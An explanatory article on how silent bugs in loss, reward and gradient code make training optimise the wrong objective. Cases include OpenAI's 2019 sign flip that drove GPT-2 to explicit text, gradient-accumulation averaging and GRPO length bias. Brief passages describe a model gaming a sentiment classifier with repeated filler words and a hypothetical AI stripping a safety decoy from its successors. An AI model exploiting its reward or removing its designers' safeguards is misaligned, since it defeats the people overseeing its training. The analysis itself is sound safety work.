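# Implementation bugs in machine-learning training and the case for verified toolchains

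## What lies between a written training objective and a trained model?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, to improve a chosen quantity. Developers write that quantity as a formula, called the written objective, and then write a program to optimise it. The quantity the program actually optimises is the executed objective, which depends on the code, the compilers and the chips. The two objectives usually agree well enough, but sometimes an error makes them differ and the run still finishes and produces a model.

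An error of this kind is different from a badly chosen objective, and one OpenAI project had both. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training language models on human judgements. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told their labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so the software was probably working as intended on a slightly wrong objective. In the same project, a software fault arose when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. A better specification helps with the copying, but addressing errors like the flipped sign calls for evidence about what the code does. One proposal for supplying that evidence is a verified toolchain, in which training code, libraries and compilers come with machine-checked proofs of what they compute.

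### One training step

To train a language model to predict text, a program draws a batch of examples from the training data and runs them through the network with its current weights. This forward pass yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the batch. A token given a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

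Next comes the gradient, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Nobody works this out by hand for billions of weights. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, describe the method that replaced hand derivation. Any numerical program boils down to elementary operations with known derivatives, and automatic differentiation combines those derivatives by the chain rule as the program runs. Their example is the function

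$$f(x_1, x_2) = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$$

at the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. For the slope in $x_1$, the logarithm contributes 1/2, the product contributes 5 and the sine contributes nothing, which makes 5.5. Backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, does the same bookkeeping from the loss backwards, so that one pass gives the slope for every weight.

Automatic differentiation computes the derivative of the program as written, even if the code differs from the formula the programmer intended. If someone had typed a minus sign in front of the product, the software would have returned −4.5, the exact slope of the mistyped function.

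The optimiser then uses the gradient to change the weights. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from them. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its reinforcement-learning course, gives the whole step in PyTorch, a widely used training framework, as four actions: clear the gradient buffers, compute the loss, run the backward pass, and step the optimiser. The backward pass adds to whatever the buffers already hold, so if a programmer forgets to clear them, each update mixes in gradients from earlier batches. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, found this omission among the real errors they collected. It is a typical silent bug, an error that changes results without a crash or a warning.

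### The reinforcement-learning version

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the software scores it without a correct next token to compare with, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the program that produces it is the reward code. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides reward sources into learned evaluators, which are themselves models, and programmatic verifiers, such as a script that runs tests on code the model has written.

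Ziegler and colleagues used a learned evaluator. Human labellers picked the best of four sampled texts, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights then wrote texts of its own, and training pushed up this quantity:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities of the answer under the trained model and the model it started from. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained model is four times as likely to give an answer as the original model was, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the answer loses about 0.14 points. The penalty kept the text coherent and kept the model near the kind of text that the reward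 model could still score reliably. Many developers have since dropped it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes the removal as common practice.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward in reinforcement learning need not be differentiable, and a failed test provides no gradient with respect to the weights. The software therefore differentiates the logarithm of the answer's probability, which varies smoothly with the weights, and multiplies the result by the reward. The average of this product over many sampled answers equals the gradient of the expected reward, though any single batch gives only an estimate. In OpenAI's teaching code, the "loss" is one line that multiplies log-probability by reward and puts a minus sign in front. Because optimisers minimise, training would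 lower the reward if the minus sign were missing.

### The layers of the pipeline

The formula is the top layer. The second layer is the training code, much of which calls frameworks that other people maintain. The third is the gradient program, which automatic differentiation derives from the training code.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so the fourth layer is a plan for splitting the work. Engineers can give each chip different examples (data parallelism), a slice of every layer of the network (tensor parallelism) or a few whole layers (pipeline parallelism), and the chips have to exchange partial results at the right moments. This layer failed in 2022 during the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model that took 384 chips and three and a half months to train. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues recount that, for the parts of the network copied onto every chip, an optimiser library limited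 the size of gradients on only the first chip, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating something else.

The fifth layer consists of kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix product. Compilers and hand-tuned libraries supply them. One PyTorch compiler bug in the same collection stopped a model from updating if the developer had previously run a forward pass without a backward pass.

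The lowest layer is hardware arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, adding 1 to 256 gives 256. Some chips are also defective and produce wrong results. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 such chips from a production cluster and found that the usual synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective devices, partly because the faults appear only with particular input data.

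Jiang, Zhou and colleagues traced 88 silent training errors to their causes. User code and frameworks accounted for 32% each, mathematical operators and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. Most cases came from resolved reports on GitHub, so the shares reflect where people have managed to diagnose errors, which may not be where most errors occur. Still, *torchtest2* (2026), which presents an automatic checker for model definitions, also describes errors spread across the training system. Of 18 errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues released, 15 were in places such a checker cannot examine, like the training loop, the data loading and the distributed machinery.

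### Four claims

Somebody who says that the trained objective matches the written one may mean any of four things:

1. The code computes the stated loss or reward.
2. The update follows that quantity's gradient, at least on average.
3. The machine runs the program that the developers wrote.
4. The arithmetic stays close enough to exact arithmetic.

The first claim is that the formula was translated correctly into code. It was false for both the flipped sign of 2019 and the mistyped minus sign above. When it is false and the other three claims are true, the machine optimises well, but for the wrong objective.

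The second claim can fail even if the first is true. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) discuss an example in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. The function ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so automatic differentiation returns 0 at x = 0 instead of 1. The problem is minor because they proved that if every layer has bias parameters (a separate adjustable offset for each neuron), automatic differentiation is correct wherever the network has a derivative.

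Estimators that people design are a bigger worry. Computing the KL penalty exactly would require summing over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from samples, and programmers put the estimate either in the reward or in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares these choices. With one common choice, an estimator known as K3 placed in the loss, training stayed stable, but the gradient is wrong on average even though the penalty's value can be right on average.

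The third claim covers everything beneath the source code, from the splitting plan down to working chips. The boundary between the second and third claims is a matter of convention. The BLOOM error makes the third claim false if "the program" means the single-machine computation the developers had in mind, but it makes the second false if the program includes the optimiser library.

The fourth claim needs a standard for "close enough", and no single threshold will work. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TTrace* that rounding errors accumulate as values pass through the network, so a difference that would be alarming in an early layer can be harmless in a late one. Reinforcement learning adds another complication, because separate programs often do the sampling and the training, and they can compute different probabilities from the same weights. *Olmo 3* multiplies its loss by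 a correction factor for this reason.

### Why training hides errors

A wrong objective doesn't stop the run or produce an error message the way a crash does, because an optimiser will improve whatever number it receives. Andrej Karpathy warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* in 2019 that a misconfigured network usually trains anyway and just works a bit worse. OpenAI advises newcomers in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher* that broken reinforcement-learning code "almost always fails silently".

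Developers watch the loss curve, but it is a weak check for bugs. The bug that Jiang, Fu and colleagues use as their running example made a model look up the wrong word representations when its work was spread over several chips. The loss took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run, and developers of a new large model generally have no correct run to compare with. In reinforcement learning, the loss is no guide at all. OpenAI's course tells readers that it does not measure performance and that they should watch the average reward instead. That advice is sound only if the reward code is correct, because the same code produces the reward curve.

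Benchmark scores are more independent, but they can also mislead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. An engineer whose reward code returned noise could have taken this for a decent run. Some researchers attribute the gain to a quirk of the update rule that amplifies the model's existing habits, while others suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark. Clay and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the prompts. They say random rewards can reinforce answers the model already favours when the prompts are a narrow set of mathematics problems, but degrade the model when the set is broad. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also finds that coin-toss rewards can bring out skills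 a model already has. However, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test. A rising score is therefore some evidence that the reward code works, but weaker evidence than it seems, especially on an old benchmark.

In reinforcement learning, errors also feed back into the training data, because each update changes the answers the model samples next. Zhang, Jia and colleagues point out that a fault in the reward can therefore affect all later learning while the job keeps running.

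### Tests, types and proofs

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one, but it is often hard to know what to expect. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, sorted silent bugs in these libraries into nine kinds and found that eight have no fully general rule for recognising a wrong result. Of the silent bugs their tool found in PyTorch, 74% had been there for more than three years.

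A type is a label for the kind of value an expression has, for instance "a matrix with 512 rows". A type checker rejects a program whose parts have incompatible types, usually before the program runs.

A proof shows, step by step, that a program meets a stated specification on every input the specification allows. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks each step. The result still depends on the specification being the right one and on whatever else the proof assumes, called its trusted base.

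Tests, type checkers and proofs would handle the mistyped minus sign differently. A common test of gradient code nudges an input, measures how the output changes and compares that with the computed slope. It would confirm the slope of −4.5, because it tests the second claim and the error violates the first. A test that compared the function's value with one worked out by hand would catch the mistake. An ordinary type checker would accept both versions, because both return a number. A proof would expose the error if the specification contained the correct function.

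## What happened when a code change flipped the sign of a reward?

The sign error occurred in 2019, while Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful tone. The model received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and wrote 24 more. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was positive, so the reward model would learn to give such text very low scores. When the code worked, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred 88% of the time over the original model's.

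A refactor, which reorganises code without intending to change what it computes, flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, the term that keeps the model close to ordinary language. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers found this remarkable because a flipped reward usually produces gibberish, whereas this model wrote readable text of the kind their instructions told labellers to rate lowest. They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

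### Why the text was readable

Ziegler and colleagues described the bug in a single paragraph and did not show the faulty code, so the way the signs combined is a matter of reconstruction. The intended reward was

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

where $r$ is again the score, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ belong to the trained and the original model. For a given prompt, the average of $R$ over the model's answers can be rearranged as

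$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^* = \frac{\rho\, e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on the trained model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the intended optimum. It takes the original model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the score.

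If the refactor had done nothing but put a minus sign in front of $R$, training would have pushed the model as far as possible from $\pi^*$. At that extreme, the model puts all its probability on whichever answer is least likely under $\pi^*$, which for a language model is gibberish. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{113}$ continuations of 24 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense that the original model would practically never write.

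If the sign of the KL penalty flips a second time, the run maximises

$$-r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

This is the intended reward with $-r$ in place of $r$, so its optimum is proportional to $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$. The model still loses points for drifting from ordinary language, but now gains points for text that the reward model scores badly.

Some made-up numbers show how different the outcomes are. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, and suppose that the model has only four possible continuations, one of each kind:

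| Continuation | Original probability $\rho$ | Score $r$ | Intended optimum | All of $R$ negated | $R$ negated, KL penalty flipped back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.30 | 2 | 96% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0 | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −3 | 0.00015% | 0% | 85% |
| Gibberish | $10^{-12}$ | 0 | almost 0% | 100% | almost 0% |

In the intended run, cheerful text has a weight of $0.30 \times e^{4}$, or 16.4, compared with 0.69 for neutral text. In the doubly flipped run, explicit text has a weight of $0.01 \times e^{6}$, or 4.03, and cheerful text falls to 0.005. In the singly flipped run, a model that always writes gibberish earns 13.8 points, and one that always writes explicit text earns 5.3.

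Flipping the KL penalty alone would also produce gibberish, which would get 13.8 points against 2.6 for cheerful text. The penalty's sign therefore determines whether the text is readable, and the score's sign determines what sort of readable text the model writes. "The reward" in the researchers' account must mean all of $R$, because flipping only the score $r$ and the penalty would have produced gibberish.

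*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai, suggests that a single variable with the wrong sign fed into both the KL term and the total reward. That would explain how one edit flipped both, but it is a guess because OpenAI never released the details.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without any KL penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The model answered every prompt with nearly the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. A reversed penalty is worse than a missing one because it rewards the model for drifting from the original model.

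The strength of the penalty also mattered. In the published sentiment runs, the software adjusted $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If a model writes only explicit text but otherwise keeps the original proportions, its divergence equals minus the logarithm of the share of explicit text in the original output. Ten nats would therefore allow this change even if only one original continuation in 22,000 had been explicit. If the faulty run used the same target, a working penalty could have kept the text fluent without preventing the model from writing only explicit text. In a singly flipped run, the same controller would have made things worse, because it raises $\beta$ when the divergence is too high, and a higher $\beta$ would then have increased the reward for drifting.

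### The Andon cord

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets an assembly-line worker signal a fault and stop the line. In their version, any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong.

The proposal makes most sense for what the researchers called online data collection, in which labellers judge new samples while the model trains. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the usual delay between writing a sample and receiving its label as about 30 minutes. If the faulty run worked this way, then while the researchers slept, labellers were reading the explicit text and could only mark it down. Doing so would have made matters worse, because the software periodically retrained the reward model on the new labels. Each such label would have helped the reward model recognise explicit text, which the flipped sign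 would then have rewarded.

Letting labellers stop a training run helps only with faults they can recognise. On ordinary sentiment comparisons, two labellers chose the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They would probably not stop a run because the stories had become slightly gloomier. Where a program computes the reward, there may be no labellers reading the output.

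An automatic stopping rule might have worked better, and the online system already collected the data for one. Some of its comparisons set two samples from the original model against two from the trained model, so that the researchers could estimate how often the trained model won. With the sign flipped, its share of wins should have fallen towards zero. A rule that stopped the run when the trained model kept losing to the original could have worked without a researcher awake. It would also have relied on new human choices, which a sign error in the reward code cannot reverse, whereas a chart of the quantity being maximised would have shown steady improvement all night.

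### Sign errors that are harder to notice

Few sign errors leave a public record, probably because a developer who finds one usually fixes it and starts again. In Ziegler and colleagues' own paper, the printed formula for the reward model's loss lacks a minus sign. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) documents a sign error in released code, from a project on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the lowest-cost way to turn one distribution into another. The method sets prices that must never add up to more than a given cost. $\xi$ is the cost minus the prices, so a negative $\xi$ means that the prices add up to more than the cost.

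The paper's loss penalises violations with the term $\min(\xi, 0)^2$, but the code computes $\max(\xi, 0)^2$. If $\xi$ is −2, which is a violation, the formula gives a penalty of 4 and the code gives none. If $\xi$ is 3, which is allowed, the formula gives none and the code gives 9. The programmer used PyTorch's clamp function with the setting "min=0", which raises negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The mistake probably happened because "min=0" looks like the paper's $\min(\xi, 0)$. The dataset records the mismatch but not its effect on the project's results.

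This was one of 92 real mismatches between papers and code that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected, 24% of which concerned the loss. They drew on GitHub complaints and reproducibility reports, so the collection does not show how common such errors are, but it does show that they are hard to spot. Of the 22 language models they asked to find the mismatches, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7%. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. A penalty on positive values looks reasonable until someone compares it with the formula, and when the researchers supplied only the code, the same two models found about a quarter of the mismatches.

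A sign error can also go unnoticed because the rest of the system adapts to it. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) reports a deliberate test of this on networks in which some layers keep updating a small set of internal weights as they process their input. Reversing those updates in two finished language models raised their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 203 and 135 times its normal level. A much smaller model trained with the reversed update from the beginning still reached 70% accuracy on a task with eight possible answers, compared with 79% for the correct sign and 12.5% for guessing.

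The small model could compensate because the outer training process still had the right sign and could adjust the other weights to suit the reversed update. In GPT-2's case, the flipped reward was the outermost objective, so no outer process could correct for it. A developer who made the sign error in the inner update from the start, and had no correct run for comparison, might well assume 70% was the method's normal performance.

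### One sign away from the worst outcome

Before the GPT-2 bug, Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a related worry about much more powerful systems in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He imagined an AI that contains an exact representation, $V$, of everything people value. Flipping one sign would make it maximise $-V$ instead, which would bring about the worst possible outcomes, including some worse than everyone's death. Yudkowsky calls the danger of such outcomes hyperexistential risk. An AI with a cruder goal might still kill everyone if its sign flipped, but it would lack the information needed to find anything worse. GPT-2's reward model had the same problem on a tiny scale, because it had learned which text labellers liked least and so gave the flipped run a target.

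People would probably notice a complete reversal early. GPT-2 went wrong quickly and obviously, and anyone who read its output would have stopped the run. An AI that started with no knowledge and trained on a negated objective would misbehave while it was still too weak to do much harm or hide anything. This is less true of language models, which acquire much of their ability before reward training begins; GPT-2 could already write fluently when it was trained on the flipped reward. Early detection also protects less against an error introduced after release, in a system that keeps learning. But a full reversal is among the easiest failures to catch in a model that has to pass evaluations before anyone uses it.

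The analogy between GPT-2 and a world-threatening AI is also loose. GPT-2's output was as bad as possible only by the labellers' rule, and only among short continuations of stories. A commenter on *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* described the actual harm as some annoyed content moderators. To seek out the worst outcomes for humanity, an AI would need an accurate model of human values, the power to act on it and no other serious fault, but most bugs just break things. Even at OpenAI, negating $R$ alone would have led to gibberish. But one edit caused both flips, so multiplying the odds of two independent errors would be the wrong way to estimate the odds of such a combination.

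Yudkowsky accepts that engineers routinely build systems that are a small error away from disaster. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close to one that gets −34, and people just try to prevent the error. He thinks this may be the best anyone can do about ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to be useful is close to one that could destroy the world. But outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, so designers can try to stay far away from them.

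One way to keep a sign flip from producing the worst outcomes would be to add a decoy $W$ to the AI's original goal $V$, making its goal $U = V + W$. $W$ rates some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the sign of $U$ flips, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper. Yudkowsky rejects this simple version because the AI could work out that only its own goal makes the event likely, and would then remove $W$ from any successor it built. The decoy could also fail if only part of the goal flipped, as happened with the GPT-2 bug, which reversed the score but left the KL penalty intact. If a bug reversed $V$ but not $W$, the AI would avoid the paper and still pursue the worst outcomes.

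Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's goal. An early AI could carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved, without a full account of human values. If it learned from labelled examples, the labellers could give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

The same idea works in the GPT-2 example. If explicit text had the same score as neutral text, 0 instead of −3, the doubly flipped run would produce explicit text 1.4% of the time instead of 85%. The correct run would also produce it more often, about 400 times as often as before, but still only 0.06% of the time. The change has to happen in the labels. If the reward model still learned the −3 and the code then raised every negative score to zero, a sign flip before that step would turn the −3 into +3, and the run would produce explicit text 80% of the time.

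Readers who commented on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* doubted that the idea would extend to human values in general. One pointed out that an AI with no preference between death and something worse would not care which it brought about if it had to choose. Another found it hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, since valuing freedom from pain means ranking it above pain. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that even an AI trained on the coarser labels might acquire the full set of values in some other way.

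## Which errors in loss and gradient code make a run optimise something else?

A flipped sign reverses an objective. Errors that only change the relative weight of its parts are harder to notice, because the model still improves. Three such errors in popular open-source training libraries became widely known in 2024 and 2025. They concern how a program averages the loss over small batches, how it treats long answers in reinforcement learning, and how it differentiates the KL penalty. Someone could argue that each was a legitimate choice.

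### Averaging the averages

When a large batch doesn't fit in a chip's memory, a program can use gradient accumulation. It splits the batch into mini-batches, runs a forward and a backward pass on each, adds up the gradients, and steps the optimiser only after the last mini-batch. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for the widely used Transformers library, gives the example of four mini-batches of eight texts, which should produce the same update as one batch of 32.

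Suppose there are $G$ mini-batches, and mini-batch $k$ has $m_k$ tokens with a total loss of $S_k$. The mean loss per token is on the left, and what many libraries computed is on the right:

$$L = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k m_k}, \qquad L_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{m_k}$$

The naive version gives the correct mean if every mini-batch has the same number of tokens. But suppose one has 10 tokens with a total loss of 30, and the other has 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The correct mean is 120/100, or 1.2. The naive version averages the two mini-batch means, 3 and 1, and gives 2.0. The gradient is also wrong, because every token should have a weight of 1/100. Instead, each token in the short mini-batch has a weight of 1/20, five times the correct weight, and each token in the other has a weight of 1/180, just over half the correct weight.

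According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by the makers of the fine-tuning library Unsloth, a researcher named Zhaofeng first noticed the discrepancy in 2021. It resurfaced in October 2024, when Benjamin Marie found that runs with gradient accumulation had a higher loss than runs without it. Unsloth's developers traced the discrepancy to the denominator in the loss. When they removed the division, the loss curves for all mini-batch sizes coincided. Adding the gradients in a more precise format had made no difference, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors built up during the addition.

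Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the fault to the default loss functions that Transformers supplied with each model for convenience. Each function averaged the loss over whatever batch it received, and the library's ready-made training loop called it once per mini-batch. This was correct for a single batch but went wrong when the loop averaged the results of several calls. The repaired version adds up the losses and divides by the number of tokens in the whole update, so the program must fetch all the mini-batches and count their tokens before the first forward pass. Hugging Face wrote the fix in less than a day and acknowledged that the problem had been in the library "for some time".

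To measure the effect, Unsloth trained LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model) on 16 texts per update, split into different numbers of mini-batches, and compared the final weights with those from an unsplit run. The distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches rose. Ordinary rounding accounted for 0.0068, so the bug's effect was roughly three to four times as large. These distances don't show whether the models got worse at any task.

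Unsloth also offered a proof that the naive average always reports a higher loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, which makes the tokens of short texts harder to predict. Without that assumption, the naive average can be too low. If the ten tokens had a total loss of 10 and the ninety had 270, the naive figure would be 2.0 and the correct one 2.8. If every token had the same loss, the two figures would match and the loss curve would not reveal the error, even though the gradient would still weight the tokens wrongly.

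The same mistake happens between chips. In data-parallel training, each chip counts only the tokens it has processed, so averaging the chips' gradients gives an average of averages. XTuner's *Loss Function*, the documentation of another training library, includes a small test of this. Six of the test's eight tokens count towards the loss, with two on one chip and four on the other. Each of the two then has twice the weight of each of the four, and the gradient differs from the single-chip gradient by more than about 1%. When the chips share their token counts first, the gradients match to within that margin.

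Sharing the counts requires an extra round of communication for every update. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), an engineer on the Transformers team recommends it for exact results, but adds that the results are very close without it and that the choice depends on the reader's computing budget. So some developers will knowingly train on a slightly wrong objective because it is faster.

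The engineer's demonstration script mistakenly shifts the target tokens twice, by one place when it builds a batch and by another in the loss function, so the model learns to predict the token after next. The post describes the resulting loss curve as "fairly smooth". The script still demonstrates the accumulation bug because both sides of the comparison have the extra shift.

The averaging problem has come back since. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, says that its reinforcement-learning loss was normalised over only the local batch, so results varied slightly with the local batch size even when the effective batch size stayed the same. In Transformers, a custom loss function still has to accept the token count. Otherwise the training loop divides the loss by the number of mini-batches, as before.

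A developer might want every example to count the same, so that a few long documents don't dominate a dataset of short answers. XTuner lets users choose between weighting by token and weighting by sample. But naive accumulation weights examples equally only if each mini-batch contains exactly one. With two per mini-batch, a text's weight depends on the length of the other text. Each token of a 10-token text counts five times as much next to another 10-token text as it does next to a 90-token one. A developer would have little reason to choose these weights, which also change whenever somebody adjusts the mini-batch size to fit a different chip.

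### Dividing by the length of the answer

In reinforcement learning, a similar division can change what kind of answer a model learns to write. The main methods here are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older general-purpose algorithm, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. In GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question. Each answer $o_i$ gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

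$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If we leave out the parts that limit the size of each step, GRPO then moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $o_i$ and the inner sum runs over those tokens. PPO's formula has the inner sum but doesn't divide by $n_i$.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out the effect of dividing by response length in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, training pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.001. This weaker penalty per token makes the model drift towards long wrong answers. Among correct answers, training favours the short ones.

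Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards causes a second distortion. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a question with one correct answer in eight and 0.5 for a question with half its answers correct, so the division raises the harder question's weight relative to the other's by about 50%. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way.

GRPO's published formula contains both divisions, so code that performs them is faithful to it. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations for language models (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), and all five divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula does not. Some of this code was older than GRPO. They suspect that the division came from pretraining, where programs pack text into contexts of a fixed length. Taking a mean there divides everything by the same constant and helps numerical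 stability. In reinforcement learning, the length varies from answer to answer, so the same operation changes the objective.

During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model's answers grew longer, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and check its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, they lengthened as the reward rose but did not grow excessively, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter. The bias therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the growth in length.

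A model of 7 billion weights trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, then a record for a model of its size. This is weak evidence for the correction itself, because the training recipe also involved a particular prompt format and choice of questions.

Later work provides stronger evidence for the length bias than for the benefit of removing the two divisions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's per-answer averaging, its wrong answers tended to be much longer than its correct ones, as expected from the bias. However, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits both divisions, on agents that search for information, and found no clear performance gain. It does not establish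 why, but suggests that the optimiser may play a part.

The same paper points out that Dr. GRPO is also biased. It trains on answers from a slightly older version of the model, and it limits the step size in a way that distorts the average. It also subtracts a group mean that includes the answer being judged, which makes the update an eighth too small on average when there are eight answers per question. This last bias is harmless because it amounts to a slightly lower learning rate.

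*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) and a method called DAPO instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in a group then has the same weight, so a long wrong answer is no longer penalised less per token than a short one. But if a question draws long answers, each token still counts for less than it would under PPO's formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to readers whose models write longer and longer answers without becoming more accurate. That is sensible advice, although by then the run has already been optimising the wrong objective for some time.

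### Differentiating the KL penalty

The third error concerns the KL penalty. With $\pi$ for the trained model and $\rho$ for the original one, the written objective usually contains

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Programs estimate this sum over all possible answers $y$ from a sample drawn from $\pi$. Three estimators are in common use, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared them in an influential blog post:

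$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\Big)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ give exactly the right value for the KL divergence, and $k_3$ usually varies less from sample to sample. $k_2$ is slightly off. But an estimator can have the right average value and still give the wrong gradient, so these properties are not enough to justify putting $k_3$ in the loss and differentiating it automatically, as GRPO does.

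To see why, start with the gradient that the program ought to follow. Changing the weights affects the KL divergence in two ways: it changes the log-ratio of each answer, and it changes how often each answer comes up. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

The second sum is zero. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, it is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1. What remains is

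$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\;\nabla\log\pi\Big]$$

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed data, so it returns only the average of $\nabla k$ and misses the effect of the weights on how often each answer comes up. The three estimators give the following averages.

- For $k_1$, the original model doesn't depend on the weights, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla\log\pi$. Its average is zero, as shown above. The penalty has no effect except to add noise.
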